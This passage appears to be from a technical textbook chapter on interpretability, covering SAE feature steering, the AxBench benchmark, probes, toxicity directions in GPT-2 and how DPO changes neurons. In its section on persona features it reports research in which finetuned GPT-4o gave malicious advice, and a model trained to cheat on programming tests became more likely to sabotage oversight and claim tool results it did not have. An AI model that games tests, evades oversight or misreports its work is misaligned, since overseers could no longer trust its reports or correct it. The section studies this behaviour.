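Steering too strongly ruins the text. Arad and colleagues used one feature to make a Gemma model write fluent sentences about a girl's hair, but when they turned the feature up further, the model wrote "hair hair hair". Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, reports that steering at a constant strength often produces a single repeated word, and therefore weakens the steering with each token.

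This probably happens because each layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so the direction of *x* matters much more than its length. Suppose two positions have perpendicular vectors of length 100, and a researcher adds to each the same third vector, perpendicular to both. If the added vector has length 25, the cosine similarity between the two positions rises from 0 to 0.06. At length 100 it rises to 0.5, and at length 400 to 0.94. When the added vector is this long, the later layers receive nearly the same input at every position, regardless of the text, and tend to produce the same word.

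The right steering strength differs between features and between models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sets it separately for each model family because the lengths of the decoder vectors vary. *Steering LLMs?* tries twenty strengths for each feature. Using one strength for all features is simpler, but a useful feature may then fail only because that strength was wrong for it.

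The layer also matters. In the two Gemma 2 models that Arad and colleagues studied, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third showed the reverse pattern, and those in between tended to score low on both. Later layers are therefore usually the better place to look for a feature that will change the text, even if an earlier layer has a feature with a more convincing label.

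### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares SAE features with other ways of controlling a model. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, taken from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which contain the concept.

One of the competing methods, DiffMean, needs only an average over each half:

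$$w = \operatorname{mean}(h^+) - \operatorname{mean}(h^-)$$

Here *h*<sup>+</sup> stands for the model's activations on texts with the concept and *h*<sup>−</sup> for those on texts without it. The researcher scales *w* to length 1 and adds it to the residual stream in the same way as a decoder vector. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector to detect the concept and steer towards it at the same time. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request.

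Each method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ten ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. Wu and colleagues tried fourteen steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

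They also tested how well the same vectors, or the encoder for SAEs, detect a concept in text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
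| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that steering through internal vectors is still "far behind" prompting and finetuning, and that SAEs are not competitive on either test.

The table also shows that how well a vector detected a concept was almost no help in predicting whether adding it would produce the concept. A linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any other method, but its direction was among the worst for steering. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

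The comparison puts SAEs at one disadvantage relative to the other methods, because Neuronpedia's labels define the concepts. If a label is wrong, steering with the SAE feature fails, while a prompt containing the label still works. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels partly explain the poor SAE scores. They say the labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

### Selecting features by their output

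Arad and colleagues replied that most of the gap comes from choosing the wrong features. They had found that features rarely combine a high input score with a high output score, and they proposed choosing by the output score. To compute it, they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and add ten times the activation of the most active feature to the feature they are testing. They then look at the twenty words that the feature's vector most promotes and find the one that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If that word has rank *r* and probability *p* in a vocabulary of size |*V*|, they compute

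$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

with and without the intervention. The output score is the difference. It takes a single run of the model and no examples of the concept.

In their first experiment, they steered with each feature and counted how many of its twenty words appeared in a continuation of up to twenty tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random did not change the average. The increase from selecting by output score is close to guaranteed, since the score already tests whether the same words become likely after one prompt.

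Their rerun of AxBench is a better test because a language model judged whole answers against the concept. The following figures are for Gemma 2 9B.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
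| LoRA finetuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it did not come from selection. At layer 31, the SAE score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before they discarded any features, and selection added another 0.083. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge could explain the first increase. At layer 20, selection made the larger difference. They also state that their features reached 90.7% of the best internal method's score at that layer, but their score of 0.546 is 87% of ReFT-r1's and 90.7% of LoRA's.

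Discarding features also discards their concepts, whereas the other methods are scored on every concept. Selecting features by output score therefore helps an engineer choose which ones to try, but it doesn't help with a concept whose only feature has a low score.

Arad and colleagues suggest that features that score high on both measures are less suitable for steering, despite their high output scores. One of them had "contact" at the top of its word list and was active on that word, but turning it up made the model write "lenses" over and over. It seems to activate on the first word of a common phrase and promote the second.

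### Results from 2026

*Steering LLMs?* describes itself as a partial rebuttal of AxBench and attributes the poor steering results more to the features' labels than to the features themselves. It replaces Neuronpedia's labels with the tags that users attach to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". A feature predicts a tag for a post if it is active on a large enough share of the post's tokens. The formula for matching features to tags gives false positives much more weight than misses. For a tag on 1% of posts, one post that the feature wrongly picks out counts as much as ten that it misses.

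The paper keeps the fifty best matches from each forum, requires a minimum output score, and uses them to steer Gemma 2 9B under AxBench's evaluation setup. On several forums, the average steering score was close to the published LoRA score but still below prompting. Prompting also scored higher here than with Neuronpedia's labels, probably because a model can work "baseball" into an answer more easily than a long machine-written description. When only the presence of the concept was scored, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed.

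Surprisingly, the output score contributed little. Features chosen only for matching a tag steered almost as well, which seems to contradict both Arad and colleagues and AxBench, where better detection brought no gain. The way the features were selected may explain the difference. The fifty matches are the cleanest cases from a very large number of feature-tag combinations, and a feature that stays active throughout posts about baseball is more likely to be involved in writing about baseball than one that is active on a single token. Such topic features may well promote what they detect, while most other features may not.

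*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives further reason not to select features by correlation alone. It tests several statistical scores across steering methods and tasks and finds that the top-scoring features are not the best set for steering. Features whose vectors resemble the direction of a trained probe worked about as well, perhaps because an SAE often splits one concept among several features.

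*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) took the ten features with the largest statistical coefficients for each task and steered with each one on separate prompts, by a quarter of a standard deviation in both directions. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering. Across the paper's four sets of results, the coefficient and the effect had opposite signs for 21% to 50% of the pairs of feature and task, where 50% is the rate expected from random guessing.

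These results narrow the dispute about AxBench but don't settle it. Well-chosen SAE features can steer much better than the benchmark first suggested, but in none of these results do they steer as well as a prompt. *Steering LLMs?* calls feature steering "controlled damage" and recommends it mainly for research, where it is useful for testing labels.

### What a successful steer proves

If adding a feature's vector makes a model write about baseball, the vector promotes baseball at that layer and strength. No number of examples from a corpus can establish this. Such examples are also subject to the illusion Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where the label depended on the corpus. *Steering LLMs?* argues that a successful steer avoids this problem and reveals the feature's true label.

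In a steering experiment, the researcher decides when the feature is active, rather than using the encoder's activations. Successful steering is therefore evidence that the feature promotes an output, but not that it detects a concept in the input or that the model needs it to produce that output.

The steering strength can also make the result misleading. The output score uses an activation ten times as high as that of the most active feature in the prompt, and ordinary text may never put the model in such a state. The vector's effect there may not show what it does in normal use. Smaller changes are closer to normal use, but their effects are harder to see in whole texts.

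A judge who checks only for baseball will not notice that the text has also become more American or less formal. Testing whether a vector is specific to baseball requires a comparison, for example with vectors for basketball and for sport in general. When steering fails, the result is even harder to interpret, because the label, the layer or the strength may be wrong.

### The toxic persona feature

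Features can also change the character that a model plays. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) built on another group's finding that finetuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on code with deliberate security holes made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues also produced it by finetuning on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

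To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran GPT-4o and its finetuned versions on 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation increased after finetuning. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that made it most misaligned, adjusting the strength of each so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. The feature that caused the most misalignment was tenth in the activation ranking.

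Only after this did they interpret the features, from top-activating texts and from vocabulary projection.

| Feature | Texts that activate it | Some of the words it most promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 10, "toxic persona" | toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | killing, attackers, executions, assault |
| 89, "sarcastic advice" | satire that recommends reckless schemes | align, preferably, mission, compose |
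| 31, "sarcasm/satire" | sarcasm in reported speech | fake, pretend, Galileo |
| 249, "understatement" | stories that play down what happens | casually, harmless, ordinary, accident |

None of the words listed for feature 89 suggest sarcasm or bad advice, and those for feature 10 suggest violence more than a type of person. The individual tokens on which these features are active also reveal little, because many of the features respond to a property of a long passage. For feature 10, the passages were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, the feature was strongly active on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving the model a role to play. Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret the feature as a simulated character with consistent traits.

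The steering result needs some care, because the feature was selected from a thousand candidates for having this effect on the same questions. The reverse experiment is more independent, and in it, subtracting the vector reduced misalignment in several models that finetuning had made misaligned. This doesn't quite show that their misalignment depended on the feature, because subtraction can remove more than the feature contributed.

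The feature's effect is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. When Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour, feature 10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas feature 31 did. No finetuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature. "Toxic persona" is therefore a reasonable label for feature 10, which is one contributor to emergent misalignment, but "misalignment" would be too broad.

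The increase in feature 10's activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Some of those models had also been used to produce the ranking, so the perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds. The feature's early rise is more convincing. Its activation had already increased substantially when only 5% of the training data was malicious code or bad health advice, but misalignment didn't appear in the models' answers to the test questions until the share of bad data reached 25% for health and 75% for code.

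The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tests, although this model scored 0% on the misalignment questions. The model was more likely to sabotage oversight, invent facts about events it could not know of and claim results from tools it didn't have. Steering the original GPT-4o with feature 10 increased the first two behaviours but not the third. A separate feature for deception was more effective at increasing the third.

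Wang and colleagues point out that this was a fairly easy case, because they knew the bad behaviour in advance, could grade it automatically and were comparing models before and after a short finetuning. When they ranked features using only the finetuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. They do not know whether the second step, finding out which features matter, would work without a known behaviour to measure.

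### Character vectors from contrasting prompts

Anthropic's persona vector method, also from 2025, finds a direction for a character trait without a dictionary of features. Researchers have a model answer questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, then subtract the average activations for the second set of answers from those for the first. This is the same calculation as DiffMean, with a trait in place of a topic. According to Wang and colleagues, another group used a similar difference between averages to find one direction for emergent misalignment. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made several misaligned models behave better.

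A contrast starts from a trait someone has already named, so labelling is less of a problem, but it cannot reveal a trait nobody thought of. Wang and colleagues say their SAE helped with this by immediately giving them hypotheses to test. A contrast also captures everything that differs between the two sets of texts. In AxBench, for instance, GPT-4o mini wrote the training examples with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so the DiffMean vector may partly reflect the two models' different styles.

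*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) combines the two approaches. It averages each SAE feature's activation over a set of texts with the behaviour and over a neutral set. It then builds a direction from the decoder vectors of the features whose averages differ most. According to the paper, such a direction should carry less unrelated material than a difference of means. That seems plausible, but a feature that responds to a difference in style between the two sets would also be selected.

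### Using features to reduce toxicity

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested SAE steering on toxic language in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They passed a list of profane and insulting terms through SAEs at two layers of each model, took the features that were active on the most terms, and discarded those whose Neuronpedia labels looked irrelevant. This left three to eight features per layer.

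They then compared removing the features with subtracting their vectors, which they did at every token, throughout the text if any token had activated a toxic feature, or only at the tokens that had activated one. They measured the strength of the subtraction in multiples of a feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data. The models continued 1,199 hard prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1.

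Removing the features lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. DPO, which finetunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers, did better on both models. Constant subtraction had a much larger effect. Subtracting one feature from layer 5 at twice the maximum activation brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero, and at 2.5 times the maximum, Gemma's fell to 0.11. At high strengths, constant subtraction beat all five existing methods in the comparison.

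GPT-2's low toxicity scores mean very little, because incoherent text is rarely insulting. GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of 250 continuations, and at strengths of 1.5 and above it judged nearly all of them incoherent. Subtracting only when a toxic feature was active preserved fluency much better but removed less toxicity. Gemma's fluency stayed about the same under most settings. Goyal and colleagues cannot say whether this is because Gemma is larger or because its SAE uses a different activation function.

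Goyal and colleagues also report that the models kept their general ability. On seven standard benchmarks, the largest losses at the highest strength were about 6% for GPT-2 and 2% for Gemma. But GPT-2 kept most of its benchmark accuracy even at a strength where it could hardly write a sentence. Benchmarks of this kind mostly compare the probabilities of a few given answers, so a model can score well on them even when it can no longer write coherent text. Goyal and colleagues interpret the same figures as a sign that the model keeps its knowledge and only struggles to find replacement words.

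The effect of these features on toxicity depends heavily on whether they are removed or subtracted. Removing them should have had a large effect if they were the main source of toxic text, so the modest reduction suggests that much of the toxicity comes from elsewhere. The large effect of subtraction shows that the reversed vectors steer the model away from toxic words. The comparison also favors constant subtraction, because Goyal and colleagues tried the features one at a time and reported the one that reduced toxicity most.

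They found the features with a list of swearwords and insults, and they note that their definition of toxicity leaves out other kinds, such as hateful or extremist language. In a small test, they asked an instruction-tuned version of Gemma about the history of a swearword and the harm that slurs do. With moderate steering on individual tokens, its answers contained much the same information but garbled some of the offensive words. A user of such a filter would want this result, which suggests that the edit affects the words more than the information the model has stored about them.

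After steering with the best single feature, Gemma's toxicity was on average 0.062 higher with a 65,000-feature SAE than with a 16,000-feature one. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one broad feature into several narrow ones. When they subtracted the vectors of all the toxic features at a layer, the difference shrank to 0.01.

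## Finding toxicity vectors in GPT-2 with a linear probe

Goyal and colleagues searched for toxic features with a list of swearwords and insults, so they could only find features that respond to such words. A linear probe starts from whole texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless, and learns a direction that separates them. If *x* is a vector from inside the language model, the probe computes

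$$p(\text{toxic} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the vector *w* and the number *b* until the probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. Because *w* has as many numbers as the residual stream, a researcher can compare it with value vectors, project it onto the vocabulary or subtract it while the model runs.

An accurate probe shows that *x* contains information about toxicity, but not that the model uses it. In the toy model with "friend" and "idiot", a probe could predict rudeness perfectly from the rudeness unit, even though that unit had no effect on the output.

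### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself, using little of what the model encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving probes a second task with meaningless answers. The main example is part-of-speech tagging with vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

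| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gains 0.1 points on the real task, but it can learn almost any tagging, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

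Two papers criticise the control-task method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a poor imitation of a linguistic task because the best model for it is one that only memorises. The control task always gives "love" the same tag, whereas in real language the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the probe alone must be responsible for accuracy on a control task. It reports a probe that reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective of the probes compared.

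Newer studies adapt the control to the shortcut that seems most likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could succeed from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. For toxicity, the obvious shortcut is the presence of a swearword. A comparable control would shuffle the labels among comments that contain the same swearwords, to test whether the probe detects anything else.

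According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property, but this claim is only about whether a probe can detect the property.

### From a probe to value vectors

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai et al., 2024) used a probe to look for toxic value vectors in GPT-2 Medium. The model has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, which makes 98,304 value vectors, each with 1,024 numbers.

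They trained the probe on 90% of a collection of 561,808 online comments from Jigsaw and tested it on the rest. For each comment, they gave the probe the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens. It classified 94% of the test comments correctly. Whether 94% is good depends on how many of the comments were toxic. If one in ten were, a probe that labeled every comment harmless would score 90%.

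Next, they kept the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe vector and applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to them. SVD first finds the unit vector *u* that maximizes the sum of (*v<sub>i</sub>* · *u*)² over all the vectors *v<sub>i</sub>*. Each later direction maximizes the same sum while being perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For the two vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), the first direction is (1, 0), which represents what they share and gives a sum of 8. The second is (0, 1), which represents how they differ and gives a sum of 2.

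Finally, Lee and colleagues read the results by vocabulary projection:

| Vector | Words it most promotes |
|---|---|
| Probe | swearwords and obscene insults |
| Layer 19, neuron 770 | swearwords, "garbage", "trash" |
| Layer 12, neuron 771 | "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant", "nonsense" |
| Layer 16, neuron 255 | "disgrace", "shameful", "coward", "unacceptable" |
| Layer 19, neuron 1438 | sexual terms |
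| First SVD direction | swearwords, "losers" |
| Third SVD direction | sexual terms, many of them about women |

Vectors similar to the probe should tend to promote the same words as the probe, so swearwords on their lists are unsurprising. The lists for neurons 771 and 255 are more informative because their words are not on the probe's list. They also show how broad the label "toxic" is. "Shameful" and "unacceptable" are common in civil criticism, and "moral condemnation" would describe neuron 255 at least as well as "toxicity". Lee and colleagues attribute the gendered character of the third direction to the dataset and the model.

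### Subtracting a vector at the last layer

To test whether these vectors affect what GPT-2 writes, Lee and colleagues subtracted one at a time from the residual stream at the last layer:

$$x' = x - \alpha w$$

The model continued 1,199 hard prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the continuations. To check for damage, the researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They also had the model continue 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, to measure word overlap between its continuations and the originals. They set α for each vector so that perplexity rose about as much as it did after finetuning with DPO, which makes the toxicity scores comparable.

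| Edit | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Subtract the probe vector | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| Subtract the first SVD direction | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |
| Subtract the value vector of neuron 770 | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |

Subtracting the probe vector lowered toxicity by 46%, and a single value vector lowered it by a third. This looks like strong evidence that the model produces toxic text by means of these directions. However, almost nothing in the model comes after the last layer, so the edit goes more or less straight to the output matrix:

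$$E(x - \alpha w) = Ex - \alpha E w$$

The term α*Ew* doesn't depend on the text, so it lowers each word's logit by a fixed amount, apart from some rescaling by the final normalisation. Suppose a swearword scores 0.2 on the probe vector and "work" scores 0. With α = 10, the swearword's logit falls by 2 relative to that of "work" in every sentence, so a swearword that was 1 logit ahead ends up 1 behind. A programmer could get the same result by attaching a list of penalties to the vocabulary, without knowing anything about the inside of the model.

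In one published example that fits this description, GPT-2's most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was a swearword. Subtracting neuron 770's value vector made "work" the most likely word and moved the swearword to second. "You are such a piece of work" is still an insult, but a classifier that relies on swearwords will probably give it a lower toxicity score. Penalizing the swearword can also improve the rest of the text, because the model continues from the milder word.

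The experiment therefore shows that these directions promote toxic words in the narrow sense that they line up with those words' output rows. It doesn't show necessity, because Lee and colleagues subtracted neuron 770's value vector at every token instead of switching the neuron off.

The choice of the last layer may also explain why the probe did so well here, while linear probes were among the worst vectors for steering in AxBench, which edited earlier layers. At the last layer, the residual stream is close to a prediction of the next word. The next word in a toxic comment is often toxic, so a direction that separates toxic comments from others should point towards the rows of toxic words. In earlier layers, the direction that detects toxicity can differ from the one that promotes toxic words.

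Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, warn that directions from probes may predict toxicity without causing it, and they propose gradients as a remedy. They had a model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and deleted each word in turn to see which ones made the continuation toxic. For each of those words, they computed how a small change in the final hidden state would affect the word's log-probability. SVD of these gradients gave a small set of directions *P*, and the edit removes a share β of the hidden state *h* along them:

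$$h' = h - \beta P h$$

They show that this is equivalent to a restricted change to the output matrix. As in sense finetuning, the gradient for a word is its output row minus the average row, so the directions are made mostly from the output rows of toxic words. They are therefore causal only in the sense that raising a word's logit makes the model write it more often. The edit does adapt to the text, because *Ph* is small when the hidden state is mostly unrelated to the toxic words. Singh and colleagues report 38% less toxicity in Mistral-7B, an open model.

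### Raising harmless vectors instead

Geva and colleagues had tried the opposite approach two years earlier. They had found that feed-forward layers influence word choice mainly by promoting words, so they tried to make toxic words less likely by promoting harmless ones. They searched GPT-2's value vectors for ones with lists of positive words such as "safe" and "thank", which took less than five minutes, and picked ten. While the model wrote, they fixed the activation of each vector's neuron at 3, a high value.

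They compared this with three other methods. In the first, they used Perspective to grade the words on each vector's list, then raised ten vectors with non-toxic lists. The second, self-debiasing, finds the words that become more likely when the prompt encourages toxic text and lowers their probability. The third is a filter that blocks words on a fixed list. The table below shows the share of continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5.

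| Method | Toxic | Threats | Profanity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 16.4% | 52.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors picked by hand | 30.8% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors picked with Perspective | 52.7% | 13.3% | 47.6% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 7.8% | 32.0% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | 16.3% | 32.3% | not reported |

The vectors that Perspective chose did little to reduce toxicity, probably because most words are harmless without being the opposite of toxic. One of GPT-2's value vectors promotes "kg", "percent" and "yards", for example, and there is no particular reason to expect that turning it up would make the output more polite. Comparing these vectors with the ones picked by hand also provides a rough control, since it shows that turning up just any ten harmless vectors isn't enough. The control is only rough because the vectors picked by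 hand also disturbed the model more, as their higher perplexity shows.

The column for threats is the best evidence that raising these vectors did more than replace bad words. A threat needs no swearwords, and the word filter hardly reduced threats, while the vectors picked by hand reduced them by 63%. These vectors act inside the model, so later layers can respond to them, which isn't possible with a subtraction at the last layer. We can't say from these experiments which approach is better overall, because Geva and colleagues report the share of texts above a threshold, Lee and colleagues report an average score, and their edits raised perplexity by different amounts.

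### What preference training does to the vectors

DPO, the finetuning method in Lee and colleagues' comparison, trains on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, a preferred one *y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected one *y*<sup>−</sup>. It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

where π is the probability under the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> the probability under a frozen copy of the original. The loss falls when the preferred text gains more, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one. Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia prompts. GPT-2 wrote the harmless continuations, and for the toxic ones they steered it with PPLM, using their own probe as the guide. The training data thus already contained the probe's idea of toxicity.

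DPO more than halved GPT-2's toxicity score, yet the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, so vocabulary projection would give practically the same word lists before and after. Instead, the toxic vectors were activated less. A neuron's activation depends on the dot product of the residual stream with the neuron's key vector, which is also fixed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up and shifted the residual stream, so it matched the toxic neurons' key vectors less well. The model therefore still had the capability to produce toxic text but mostly stopped using it.

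Lee and colleagues attributed the drop in toxicity to these neurons becoming less active, but they didn't measure how much of the drop this explained. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, measured it in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They trained four models with DPO. Then, in the original models, they set the activations of the 256 neurons closest to the probe to their average values after DPO and left all other neurons alone. If the toxic neurons fully explained the drop, this should have reduced toxicity as much as DPO had.

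| Model | Share of DPO's effect from 256 toxic neurons | Neurons with a negative average activation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 50% |

When they used only neurons with a toxic word among their top ten, the share was 20% in GPT-2 and at most 2% in the other models. (Yang and colleagues scored toxicity with Detoxify, which gives unmodified GPT-2 Medium 0.545 instead of Perspective's 0.453, so only the proportions are comparable with the earlier study.)

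### Neurons with negative activations

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's contribution along the probe direction changed. The contribution is the activation times the value vector's dot product with the probe, so its sign depends on both. A value vector that points away from toxicity pushes the model towards toxicity if its activation is negative. The next table uses invented numbers to show the four ways a neuron's contribution can decrease.

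| Value vector · probe | Activation before and after DPO | Contribution before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.50 → 0.40 | +0.50 → +0.40 |
| +1 | −0.05 → −0.08 | −0.05 → −0.08 |
| −1 | 0.30 → 0.35 | −0.30 → −0.35 |
| −1 | −0.10 → −0.06 | +0.10 → +0.06 |

Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons like the one in the first row. In GPT-2 Medium, setting all neurons of that type to their values after DPO lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.407. Doing the same to neurons of the type in the last row as well lowered it to 0.216, close to DPO's 0.210. Some neurons of the type in the last row have toxic words at the bottom of their lists.

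Yang and colleagues attribute the negative activations to the models' activation functions, which let slightly negative values through. That makes sense for GPT-2, but the other three models compute an activation by multiplying two numbers, the second of which can be positive or negative. This alone would make about half of the activations negative, which is the proportion Yang and colleagues found.

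Copying DPO's changes to all four types of neuron together reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma. This is weaker evidence for the four types than it seems, because Yang and colleagues selected neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell and left out the 42% to 48% whose contribution rose. Copying only the changes that reduce toxicity should have a large effect whatever the neurons encode. Yang and colleagues also found no correlation between a neuron's change in activation and its similarity to the probe. The best-supported result is that a few neurons with toxic word lists explain only a small part of what DPO does.

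An edit that uses no activations from the DPO model is a better test of the distributed account. Yang and colleagues took the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that should lower toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, although the F1 score fell, for example from 0.225 to 0.196 in Llama. They then replaced the probe with the difference between the average embeddings of five toxic words and five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "thanks". Toxicity was higher than with the probe in every model (0.282 against 0.203 in GPT-2) but still far below the original level. Ten words were thus enough to achieve much of the reduction obtained with a probe trained on half a million comments, which again suggests that the probe direction has a lot to do with vocabulary.

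Yang and colleagues also tried using the first three SVD directions instead of one probe, but gave up because 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another. They take this as a sign that the directions conflict, but three independent coin flips would also give a mix of heads and tails 75% of the time. We should expect this figure if most value vectors have nothing to do with toxicity, which is a reason not to call a neuron "toxic" or "anti-toxic" based only on the sign of a dot product.

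### Toxic training data and the toxicity direction

How easily a probe can find toxicity may also depend on how much of it the model saw in training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from superposition and suggest that a rare feature may overlap more with other features than a common one does. They define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature:

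$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where every *v* has length 1. Subtracting a highly entangled direction also removes part of another feature. They trained tiny transformers with a four-dimensional residual stream on artificial sequences with twelve features. When four of the features were rare in the training data, they were more entangled than the others, and adding data on them brought their entanglement down towards the average.

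Li and colleagues then trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus increasing amounts of text from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total. They probed every attention head for toxicity. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model with the most 4chan text than in the one with none (p = 0.0002), and more heads reached high accuracy. About 11 of the 50 tokens closest to the best probe direction were toxic, compared with 6 in the model without 4chan text.

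Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic. But when Li and colleagues steered the 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity, adding toxic training data made the output less toxic up to a point, after which toxicity rose again. They stress that 25% toxic data is deliberately excessive and not a recommendation.

They conclude that toxic data makes the representation of toxicity less entangled. Their evidence comes from the tiny transformers, where they could measure entanglement. In OLMo-1B they measured probe accuracy, which can rise because the model represents toxicity more strongly, even if the toxicity direction overlaps with other features as much as before. There is also reason for caution about the p-value, because each mixture had only two training runs and heads from the same run are not independent. The steering result is more direct evidence that toxicity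 became easier to remove, whatever the reason.

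## Testing whether a Backpack sense is specific to toxicity

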